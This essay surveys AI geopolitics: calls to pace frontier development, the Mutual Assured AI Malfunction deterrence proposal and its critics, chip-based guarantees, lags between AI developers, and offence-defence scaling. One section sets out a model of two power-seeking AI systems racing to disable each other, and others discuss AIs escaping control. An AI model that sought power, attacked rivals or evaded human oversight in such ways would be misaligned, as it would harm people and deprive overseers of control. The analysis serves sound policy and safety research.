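In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI developers to "pace the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of several rival companies soon supported him, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter that urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

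This makes it harder to argue that nobody in the industry wants to slow down. But it doesn't show that companies will slow down, because a chief executive can support a joint slowdown without giving anything up while each company waits for the others. Critics also warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits. That concern is reasonable, since a slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leaders most.

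Trump played down the calls and said that a smart president was all the restraint AI needed. Yet on 25 September, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

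An incident channel could reduce the risk that a misunderstanding starts a war. The dialogue could help the two governments reach a shared view of the dangers, which makes mutual restraint possible in Abraham and colleagues' model. Neither limits what a country may build or lets anyone inspect it. The next exchange is due by November.

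## The case for deterrence between AI powers

A government that fears a rival's AI project and has no treaty right to inspect it may threaten to attack it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that such threats could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States threaten to sabotage any project that aims at AI dominance, which deters each of them from trying to seize it.

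### The strategy and its three parts

A state that builds and controls a superintelligence may be able to dominate every other state. If it loses control, everyone may die. Other states lose in both cases, so they have reason to disable the project before it succeeds. A state that understands this should not expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so it has little reason to begin one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a rough version of this standoff already exists, because the largest AI projects need huge data centres that other states can find and attack.

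Deterrence deals with rival states, while the second part of the strategy, nonproliferation, deals with terrorists, who have no data centres to threaten. Governments would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and make sure AI systems refuse to help with biological weapons. Under the third part, competitiveness, a country would make its own AI chips instead of depending on Taiwan, and use AI widely in its economy and armed forces. The strategy is modelled on Cold War policy, which combined nuclear deterrence with controls on nuclear materials and containment of the Soviet Union.

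The parts of this strategy conflict in some ways. Security that keeps thieves away from a model also keeps out foreign spies, but deterrence works better if those spies can see what a rival is doing. A country with more chips of its own also gives its rivals more to disable.

The paper is free, and its standard version needs no technical background. It doesn't clearly separate its forecast from its recommendation. A defender of the paper, commenting on a critical article, wrote that it argues both that states can already cripple each other's projects and have reason to, and that they should keep it that way as the technology changes.

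### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Under nuclear deterrence, each side can own the weapons but faces retaliation if it uses them. The attacker ends up worse off even if its attack succeeds, which strategists call deterrence by punishment. Under MAIM, states mostly threaten to make the forbidden project fail, which is deterrence by denial. To carry out that threat, a state would have to strike before its rival has attacked anyone.

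In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They think AI lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence between AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | No agreed level of AI progress |
| Warning | Sensors detect missiles in flight | A project may be hidden or look harmless |
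| Identifying the attacker | Usually easy | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Ability to respond after an attack | Very likely to survive | Unknown |
| Effect of the response | Devastating and nearly certain | Uncertain |
| Risk of losing control | Low, since warheads don't launch themselves | Possibly high |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments have thought about them |

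Nuclear deterrence did not have all these features at first either. In the 1950s the superpowers' bombers were vulnerable, and both sides took years to build forces that could survive a first strike. But AI powers might not have years to do the same.

The risk of losing control of AI may help deterrence by giving rivals a second reason to intervene. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja make this point in their reply to the critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that even a state's allies should be alarmed if it lets AI systems design their successors with little human oversight.

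### A line that both sides can see

David Abecassis tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a short, free essay. He thinks the biggest problem is the lack of a red line that states can describe clearly, rivals can monitor, and nobody can get around. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the essay as Abecassis's own view.

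Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without people. He expects a recursion to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. Abecassis replies that it might go much faster, and that the line is at about the last point when anyone could react. An AI that writes ordinary business software may also be able to do much of the research, so a state could have nearly everything it needs for a recursion without crossing the line.

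A state can also approach the line in small steps. If AI does a fifth of a country's AI research this year and a quarter next year, neither figure looks like a reason for war. Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, so a line at full automation leaves much progress unrestricted.

The paper's defenders answer that governments can discuss red lines and revise them. They also say that the gap between countries matters more than any absolute level of AI. They single out a recursion because, as in Bostrom's account of the takeoff, it could turn a lag of a few months into an enormous difference in ability.

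Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which rivals could see far more easily. But a line drawn there would rule out a lot of useful AI, so it amounts to a different policy that stops advanced AI altogether, not just its final stage.

### Knowing what the rival is doing

Spies have to judge an AI project's capabilities from a distance, when even its developers often cannot judge them. Abecassis points out that companies fail to predict how well their next model will do at a particular task, such as finding flaws in software. A finished model can also improve considerably with better tools.

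*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat is supposed to apply when a rival crosses a line, and without inspections nobody can tell whether it has. A state could instead threaten other targets, such as property unrelated to AI, but he calls this blackmail and expects governments to resist it.

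Poor intelligence could also lead to attacks on harmless projects. Suppose 2 per cent of large projects are dangerous, and an agency flags 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about 27 per cent of the projects it flags would be dangerous. Karl Mueller, in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military. He adds that the US government has limited influence over such claims, because AI companies have strong reasons to make them to investors.

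### An attack that would work

Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Physical attacks would have to hit chips spread over many sites. In the strategy games Abecassis has taken part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly. He admits the sample is small.

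Sabotage can stop a project only if each attack delays it by at least as much time as the rival needs to prepare the next one. Suppose a project needs 24 months of work. If a rival sets it back by three months once a year, it will take about 32 months. If the rival sets it back by a full year every year, it will never finish. Smaller delays could still help if governments used the time to negotiate.

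Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer precedent than nuclear deterrence. In 1981 Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor, but some historians think the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret weapons programme. A country whose data centre is attacked may likewise rebuild underground or spread its computing over many smaller sites, as Wildeford and Delaney expect.

Defenders of MAIM want states to keep their projects vulnerable. States might agree to concentrate their computing, reveal where it is and not fortify it. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily do this, since its AI industry is large, has many spare parts and belongs to several private companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. Mueller notes that a state can deter attacks by placing likely targets near civilians,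 because an attack would then seem more likely to escalate. Building data centres far from cities may therefore make attacks on them more likely.

Retaliation against the attacker's own AI projects might not deter it either. Mueller cites a March 2025 RAND commentary on the paper, co-written with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, for the point that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own project to destroy a more valuable one. If the leader is six months from superintelligence and the follower is two years away, and attacks force both to start again, the leader loses its 18-month lead. The threat of sabotage therefore restrains a leader more than a follower, which suits anyone who wants several powers to survive. But the follower also has a reason to attack well before the leader has done anything reckless.

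### A threat that the rival believes

Even a state that could stop a rival's project might be afraid to try. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer some risk of American dominance to some risk of nuclear war. Most people also regard training an AI as normal business and would be outraged by a missile strike on a data centre.

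Suppose China's leaders rate the present balance of power at 100, American dominance at 20 and nuclear war at 0. Suppose they also think an attack on an American project has a 20 per cent chance of causing nuclear war and, if war does not follow, a 50 per cent chance of ending the project. Attacking is then better only if they put the chance that the project will lead to American dominance above about 42 per cent. If the attack has only a 25 per cent chance of ending the project, that threshold rises to 62.5 per cent.

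These numbers are invented, but they show why the critics care so much about what governments believe. A leader who gives superintelligence a one in ten chance of upsetting the balance of power won't risk a war over it. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examine such decisions in a RAND working paper on preventive attack (2025). Rendall and colleagues cite it to support their own doubts about such a war, but they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Leaders may accept such risks if they think their rival will otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage.

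The AI Frontiers essay argues that powerful states will have the foresight to consider aggressive measures, and expects national security officials to understand the stakes. They probably will by the time a recursion is under way, but it is still unclear how much risk of war a president or general secretary would accept. And a threat that becomes believable only at the last moment doesn't discourage anyone from racing until then.

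China may also not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it might let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the results and try to make better use of them. Defenders of MAIM count theft as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the countries. That is reasonable if the worry is that one country will dominate, but theft increases the risk of losing control, since two countries would then have the dangerous system.

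Secret attacks are easier to get away with but make poor threats. A developer might blame a failed training run on its own mistake and so learn nothing about its rival's resolve. Mueller recommends that states get better at tracing attacks, since nobody can retaliate against an unknown attacker. He also notes that the attacks that are easiest to hide may do the least damage.

The side that is ahead also has a reason to attack. A state that already had AGI might try to keep its advantage by disabling everyone else's projects. Mueller also cites Burdette and Demelash for this possibility. MAIM can prevent such an attack only if it stops states before they build AGI.

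### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

A nuclear power's fear of a rival's AI project depends largely on whether AI could destroy or disable its nuclear weapons. If AI can't, the country has much less to fear from falling behind and less reason to attack. If it can, the country has to act while its nuclear threats are still credible.

Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the larger and more skilful side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear destruction. A weaker country can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but it can deter an invasion without a powerful ally.

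To undo this, AI would have to make either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence possible. A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads at about the same time. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 targets has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Edward Geist, whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) Fearon draws on, argues that combining the data from all the sensors may be too hard for any computer, especially if the defender uses decoys. If AI made the oceans transparent, submarines could move to large inland lakes, like Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces cannot follow. A cyberattack on command systems would probably disable them only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

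Missile defence looks even harder. A shield with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead has only a 5 per cent chance of stopping all 300, and on average three get through. The attacker can also use missiles that change course unpredictably, or weapons other than missiles. Russia, apparently worried about American defences, has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo. An attacker could also smuggle in a small bomb, which a country that cannot keep out drugs may be unable to prevent. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

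These percentages hold only if the attacker's odds against each target or warhead are independent of the others. One discovery could make every submarine visible at once, and then the attacker's chances would not shrink with each extra target. The defender would have to find a countermeasure before the attacker used the discovery. Fearon shows that many countermeasures exist but not that a country could have them ready in time, particularly if AI speeds up the attacker's research and not the defender's.

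Rendall and colleagues also object to a passage where Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet imagine, and prefers to ask what it could not do. They answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely, as viruses were before modern medicine. They also compare people who speculate about whether such a system could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This comparison gives no reason to expect any particular breakthrough, and it would support almost any fear equally well. Fearon does admit that his argument fails if AI can control people's minds.

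Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike look somewhat more promising, and that states would respond with new weapons and riskier ways of controlling them. He thinks a planned attack is unlikely, but sees more danger in a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. For the next several years, his case seems stronger than that of people who expect a sudden disarming strike, but it becomes less certain the further AI moves beyond human abilities.

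Fearon's conclusion is a problem for MAIM, because if nuclear powers are safe from conquest, they have little reason to risk war over a rival's AI unless they fear that the AI will escape control. His essay also explains nuclear strategy well for newcomers. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (IAPS, December 2025), a free review, is the best guide to the wider argument. It sets out the case for MAIM claim by claim, with critiques and responses.

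### Whether a faster race would be steadier

In the same volume, Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could be safer, because rivals would spend less time guessing how close the others are to AGI. She thinks similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962.

Kreps also expects AGI to help governments predict the results of sanctions, blockades and military moves. If rivals used similar simulations, they might agree more often about which actions would lead to war. Governments and companies could run separate systems but share methods for testing them. She assumes that rivals can see some evidence of each other's progress, such as test results and the amount of computing power in use.

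The argument depends mostly on that assumption. A fast, secret race would leave governments as uncertain as a slow one, with less time to find out the truth, and slow, open development would also reduce the uncertainty. Kreps concedes that a state may lose by being open if its rival stays secretive, and that China might prefer secrecy. She expects AGI in 15 to 30 years, so what she calls "faster" may still seem slow to people who expect it within a few years.

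Miles Brundage gives evidence in the same volume that speed has drawbacks. AI companies sometimes kept a finished model for many months before releasing it, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to test one. Fearon thinks it plausible that faster progress would make panicked decisions more likely. Better predictions wouldn't always calm a rival either, because if both sides correctly forecast that one of them is about to fall far behind, that side may have the motive for preventive war that Fearon described in 1995.

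### Assurances built into chips

Countries could reassure each other instead of making threats. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a processor to each advanced AI chip to provide evidence of what the chip has done and limit what it can do. A country could then show that its data centres were following agreed rules without revealing everything inside them.

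Rivals would have to trust the extra processor, and each might suspect the other of building in a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each supply a processor, and that the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors could also examine a random sample of new chips. Testing one in 1,000 would give them a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered chips, and testing one in 200 would raise that to more than 99 per cent.

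Sampling is much less useful against theft, because altering just one chip might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model. States would also have to register or replace existing chips and watch for secret factories. Aarne and Petrie think an international body could set up a basic version fairly quickly and add stronger guarantees later. The report is free and its opening sections are readable, but a newcomer will need the overview in the first part of the series.

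Brundage would combine such checks with threats. States would first agree on safety standards and trace how developers use computing power. A country that broke the rules could lose access to chips or face sanctions, and in extreme cases other members might threaten force. This would give deterrence the clear line that Abecassis says it lacks, since a state could point to a rule that its rival had accepted. But the United States and China would have to agree on the rules first, and Brundage warns that earlier arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation.

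## How long a lead would have to last

Rules of this kind could take years to negotiate, and a leading AI project might not give its rivals that long. Whether it can impose its will on them depends on how soon it can act and how soon they can protect themselves. Bostrom compares the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare it with the time needed to prepare an attack, and in their model the length of the takeoff makes no difference.

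### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The model has two AI systems, a leader and a follower, and each seeks power for itself. Takeoff here means the period from a system's creation until it acts on its own and can plan an attack or a defence, so takeoff may end well before the system is superintelligent. Once the leader's takeoff ends, it prepares an attack that will permanently disable any rival without a finished defence. The follower starts preparing a defence as soon as its own takeoff ends.

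Let *T* be the length of takeoff, *L* the lag between the two systems, *A* the attack time and *D* the defence time. Counting from the leader's creation, the attack is ready after *T* + *A* and the defence after *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader wins if

*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, which simplifies to *A* < *L* + *D*

Takeoff time cancels out because both systems have to go through takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two numerical cases, shown here in days from the end of the leader's takeoff.

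| | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Attack ready | Defence ready | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 | 6 | 3 | Day 6 | Day 63 | Almost 100% |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 | 30 | 3 | Day 30 | Day 18 | 0.3% |

A quick attack is ready 57 days before the follower's defence, whether takeoff lasts ten days or ten years. If the attack is slow, the follower finishes its defence 12 days before the attack is ready.

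The chances in the last column are not exactly 100 and 0 per cent because each number is the middle of a range. The ranges are narrow, which makes the results look more certain than they should. If the standard deviation of the slow attack time is 15 days instead of 3, the chance of a single winner rises from 0.3 per cent to about 22 per cent.

Someone who can't estimate these times can still judge which are longer. The leader always wins if the lag is longer than the attack time, or if a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack. In another of the paper's examples, someone expects a lag of months but attacks and defences that take days, and is 92 per cent sure that at least one of the two conditions holds, so the chance of a single winner is at least 92 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think that both conditions are fairly likely, partly because research on cybersecurity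 suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides spend little.

### When the speed of takeoff still matters

Takeoff time cancels out only if it is the same for both systems. Suppose the follower starts 60 days after the leader, whose takeoff lasts 90 days. If the follower copies the leader's methods and needs only 60 days, the leader finishes just 30 days ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax" that makes aligned systems slightly less capable than unaligned ones, so an aligned follower might instead fall further behind.

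Speed also matters because a system that improves quickly can probably plan quickly too. If better AI cuts the slow attack in the table from 30 days to 10, and the defence from three days to one, the leader wins, because the attack takes less time than the 15-day lag plus the one-day defence. The paper gives an example of the opposite change. With an attack time of 100 days, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, the leader wins by a single day. If both systems have fewer resources, so that attack and defence each take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days but the defence is ready after 126, and the leader no longer wins. Faster AI therefore favours a single winner, unless the lag shrinks at the same rate.

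The model's results also differ from Bostrom's account of the "crossover", after which the leader's abilities quickly pull ahead of the follower's. In the model, passing the crossover doesn't help the leader, because a finished defence stops any attack, however capable the attacker is. This assumption is hard to believe if one system has become vastly more intelligent than the other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff would matter again if the chance of winning depended on relative ability.

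### Assumptions that favour the attacker

Several other assumptions help the leader. It knows it is ahead, attacks without weighing the downsides, has only one rival and cannot make a deal. The follower can't start its defence until its own takeoff is over.

A leader that weighs the costs may hold back. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 40. It will attack if its chance of winning is above one in three. If retaliation reduces the value of a failed attack to 0, that chance must be above 60 per cent. But a leader that is 92 per cent sure of winning will attack unless failure is worth less than −400, so only very severe retaliation would deter it.

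Doubt about who is ahead has a larger effect. A system that thinks it is equally likely to be 60 days ahead or 60 days behind has to consider that its rival may strike before its own attack is ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect such a system to defend itself, so they suggest keeping AI systems uncertain about each other's progress. Kreps wants rivals to see each other's progress, because she thinks they will then make fewer mistakes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain that information usually prevents wars by helping the two sides reach a bargain, but the AIs they describe cannot bargain.

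More rivals make victory harder, because the leader has to divide its resources and beat every one of them in time. If it has a 92 per cent chance against each of four rivals, and the chances are independent, it has a 72 per cent chance of beating all four.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that bargaining would save the follower. After the follower made concessions, the leader would still gain by attacking, and the concessions would have made it stronger. One reader suggests in reply that AIs might be able to make agreements they cannot break, which would in effect merge them into a singleton. The same reader expects more realistic models to favour the leader, since it could use its information and resources in many ways besides a single attack.

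Defenders could also shorten the defence time by finding and fixing weaknesses in their computers before any dangerous system exists. States already have much of their defence in place. If a state has a nuclear arsenal that can survive a first strike, a lead of any length is useless against it unless the attacker finds a way around the arsenal. The model is a better guide to fights between AI systems over computers, which is what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein had in mind, than to war between the United States and China. The paper's early sections need only simple arithmetic, while the later ones use a lot of probability notation.

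### How far apart developers are now

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the figure is also a rough guide to how far China trails the United States.

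The best open model is as good as a closed model from four months earlier, but catching up with today's best closed model may take longer. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, draws the same distinction with a different index. The open Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model was already at 60.

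The real gap may also be wider than public tests show, because developers can tune their models to those tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. For cyber skills, which are especially relevant to attacks by AI systems, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

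The lag between open and closed models has varied. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, but DeepSeek released a capable open reasoning model four months after OpenAI previewed its first.

The leading companies are closer to each other. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on Epoch's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year, and no later model has lasted much more than three months. In some of these changes, both models came from the same company. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro outscored GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released seven weeks before.

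These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. A company may be using a better one internally, and a government project might publish nothing.

### Whether a few months is a long time

A four-month lead would be ample for an attack that takes a week to prepare, but far too short for one that takes roughly seven years, the time between the discovery of fission and the first nuclear test. For each of three lags, the table shows the longest attack time, in months, with which the leader would still win. The lags are the median time at the top of Epoch's index, the average gap between open and closed models, and the gap in cyber skills.

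| Lag | Defence takes a tenth as long as the attack | Half as long | Nine-tenths as long |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 weeks | 1.8 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 4 months | 4.4 | 8 | 40 |
| 6.5 months | 7.2 | 13 | 65 |

If defence is quick, a four-month lead is enough only for attacks that take less than about four and a half months, but if defence is nearly as slow as attack, it is enough for one that takes more than three years. The balance between attack and defence can therefore matter more than the size of the lead. The table assumes that today's lags would persist once AI systems could attack one another, but nobody knows whether they would.

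How long a lead would have to last depends on the kind of attack. Breaking into a rival's data centre may take an AI days or weeks, so even a seven-week lead could be enough. Finding and destroying every missile submarine would require building and deploying new equipment, which would give the rival months or years to respond. Someone who expects a single AI to defeat the others online can therefore also expect several nuclear powers to survive, without contradiction.

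### What could lengthen or shorten the lead

The usual reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI could do AI research. But faster progress doesn't by itself put the follower further behind in time. In Bostrom's example of a year-long takeoff, the gap in ability became enormous, but the follower stayed six months behind because it sped up too when it reached the same point.

The lead grows if the follower can't get the same speed-up, perhaps because it has too few chips or can't discover the leader's methods. A leader that starts four months ahead and works twice as fast as the follower for a year would extend its lead to sixteen months of ordinary progress.

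Since GPT-4, models from one company have stayed at the top of Epoch's index for much shorter periods. This is some evidence against a runaway lead so far, because such a feedback loop should lengthen those periods if it were already making leads permanent. But the loop may not have become strong yet, and it could begin with a system that its developer keeps private. The gap between open and closed models has grown from three months to four, but this increase is too small to be strong evidence.

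Computing power has not given its owners a long lead either. Epoch estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi scored only about two points lower, but it came out more than five months later. This suggests that followers can come close to a leader's earlier model with far fewer chips, but not that they can take the lead. Chips also matter after training, because an actor with ten times as many can run many more copies of the same AI to plan an attack or repair its defences. A follower with an equally good model but fewer chips might therefore still defend itself too slowly.

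*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser until 2025, and Tal Feldman, describes the main ways a rival can catch up. It can spy on the leader, obtain leaked model weights, find better ways to train on old hardware, or use distillation (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one). Sullivan and Feldman think the hardware, infrastructure and skilled people behind a model may be much harder to reproduce than the model itself, which may be easy to copy.

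Theft can cut a long lead to weeks if the rival has the chips to run the stolen model. Distillation normally requires access to the leader's model, so the leader could prevent much of it by keeping its best model private. But it would then lose the income from selling access, and it may need that income to pay for the next model.

### What experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts in the spring of 2026 how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report that 46 per cent expected this ability to stay concentrated and 54 per cent expected it to spread. Most answers were near one end of the scale or the other, and only 10 per cent were close to the middle. Brandt and Segal suggest that the experts may disagree about whether larger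 models will keep getting better at a predictable rate, or understand "diffusion" differently.

The survey defined full concentration as two or three actors and full diffusion as dozens, so respondents had no option for a single winner. It also asked who could build advanced AI, not who could overrule the others. Even the 54 per cent may therefore include people who expect one country to dominate.

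Respondents also said what would change their forecasts. More than 60 per cent thought that a government takeover of a leading AI company, or a serious accident, would concentrate AI. More than 65 per cent thought that a major open-source release would spread it. Fifty-three per cent thought that a war or other conflict between the United States and China would concentrate AI, and 43 per cent thought that a binding treaty would. Brandt and Segal suggest that this last group was thinking of nuclear treaties, which limited the number of countries with the bomb.

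The survey's main result depends partly on who answered. Only 32 per cent of those aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with 61 per cent of those aged 35 to 49, and the older group was the largest. Only 39 per cent of the 362 respondents rated themselves as familiar with technical developments in AI, and those who gave their location were mostly in North America. The survey is a good record of what foreign policy specialists think, but it is weak evidence about what will happen.

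Chatham House expects the AI industry to become more multipolar if current trends continue. Governments are spending more on defence and want to depend less on foreign suppliers, which could help companies in places like Europe, Israel and South Korea. If investors lose patience with the enormous cost of the most advanced models, attention may turn to cheaper models that are good enough, which would make it easier for smaller countries to compete. Chatham House calls the paper's conclusions "inevitably speculative".

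This forecast is about markets, and it could be right even if the outcome is unipolar. A country might have many successful AI companies and still be unable to resist a state with a much stronger system. The forecast matters more for polarity if the new suppliers let countries keep their armed forces and power grids running without the leader's permission.

### Scenarios without probabilities

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five possible futures, arranged by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. In "The Plateau", companies run out of good training data, so extra computing power helps them less and others catch up. In one version, a company makes a breakthrough in 2027, rivals hire away its researchers, and an open-weight developer matches it four months later. The company loses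 its lead before it can do much with it, but outsiders remove the open-weight model's safeguards and criminals use it for a wave of hacking.

In "Big AI", computing power remains the key to progress. A handful of American companies control the chips, cloud services and customers, and newcomers can't afford to compete. One ending is about what would happen if these companies became too powerful even for governments to challenge. The two scenarios lead to opposite distributions of power mainly because they make opposite assumptions about what more computing power can achieve.

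The early part of "The Plateau" already looks doubtful. In that scenario, progress levels off during 2026, but the best score on Epoch's index rose by about nine points between August 2025 and April 2026. The scenarios are free and read like short stories. They are useful for seeing where different assumptions lead, but not as forecasts.

Sullivan and Feldman build eight possible worlds from three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether catching up will be hard, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced systems. Four of the worlds include superintelligence.

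| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| China races | Something between an arms race and a space race, with a possibly lasting advantage for the winner | Superintelligence spreads quickly to many actors |
| China does not race | The United States stands alone, at least for a time | The United States leads alone, but only briefly |

Sullivan and Feldman advise deciding which world is most likely, then checking that a policy would not be disastrous in the others. For example, strict controls on chip exports make most sense if catching up is hard, and would be nearly useless if China had good chips of its own. The framework is useful because people who argue about such policies often disagree about these assumptions without noticing. But Sullivan and Feldman give no probabilities, and they consider what the United States should do, not what would be best for the world.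 The essay is easy to read. *Foreign Affairs* published it, and the website Kritik Bakis has a free copy.

Their question about catching up covers only the length of the lead. They think the United States might try to stop others from reaching superintelligence even if its lead were brief, and whether it could succeed in time depends on how long stopping them would take. They want intelligence agencies to track how quickly rivals reproduce new abilities, as Epoch already does for released models. It would be much harder to estimate how long an attack would take, because governments keep their most serious plans secret and the attacks that matter most have never happened.

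## Whether more investment favours attack or defence

Attackers and defenders can both act faster by using more people, money or computing power, and AI could soon multiply what both sides can do. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argue that if both sides double their efforts, the two increases often don't cancel out. In their models, growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

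### Why the amount invested matters

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a contest success function, a formula for how much success an attacker can expect given what each side invests. Investment can mean money, troops or hours of work, and success can mean land captured or computers broken into.

Sean Lynn-Jones's definition of the balance implies that only the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's matters. If $3 million of offence is just enough to beat $1 million of defence, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million. Under Glaser and Kaufmann's measure, the ratio an attacker needs can change with the defender's spending, though they don't draw attention to this. For example, an attacker can walk around a wall that covers half a border, so paying for the other half makes the first half far more useful. France built the Maginot Line along only part of its eastern border, partly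 because of the cost, and Germany went around it in 1940.

In the model of a ground invasion, a defender guards a front that could be attacked at, say, ten points. It doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates its troops, but only one unit can usefully fight at each point. The attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it meets, and the rest break through. If each side has two units, the attacker can fill two points. At each point it meets 0.2 units of defenders, loses 0.4 units and gets 0.6 through, so 1.2 units get through in total.

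| Units on each side | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Units that break through |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

At first, larger armies let the attacker overwhelm more weakly held points. Later the defender has enough troops everywhere, and no weak points remain.

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so Germany had to spread its forces along the coast. With much larger armies on both sides, Germany could have held every plausible beach. The Allies could not have concentrated their forces much further, because they already had too many troops for the space on Sword Beach. With much smaller armies, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve their aims.

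### Finding flaws in software

The same reasoning applies to "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Both sides search for flaws, and the defender fixes those it finds. When neither side searches much, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use most of those it finds, but when both search very thoroughly, the defender has fixed nearly all of them.

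As an illustration, suppose that a program has 100 flaws and that each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker succeeds if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed:

Chance of success = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^100

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws only the attacker finds | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---:|---:|---:|
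| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 63% |
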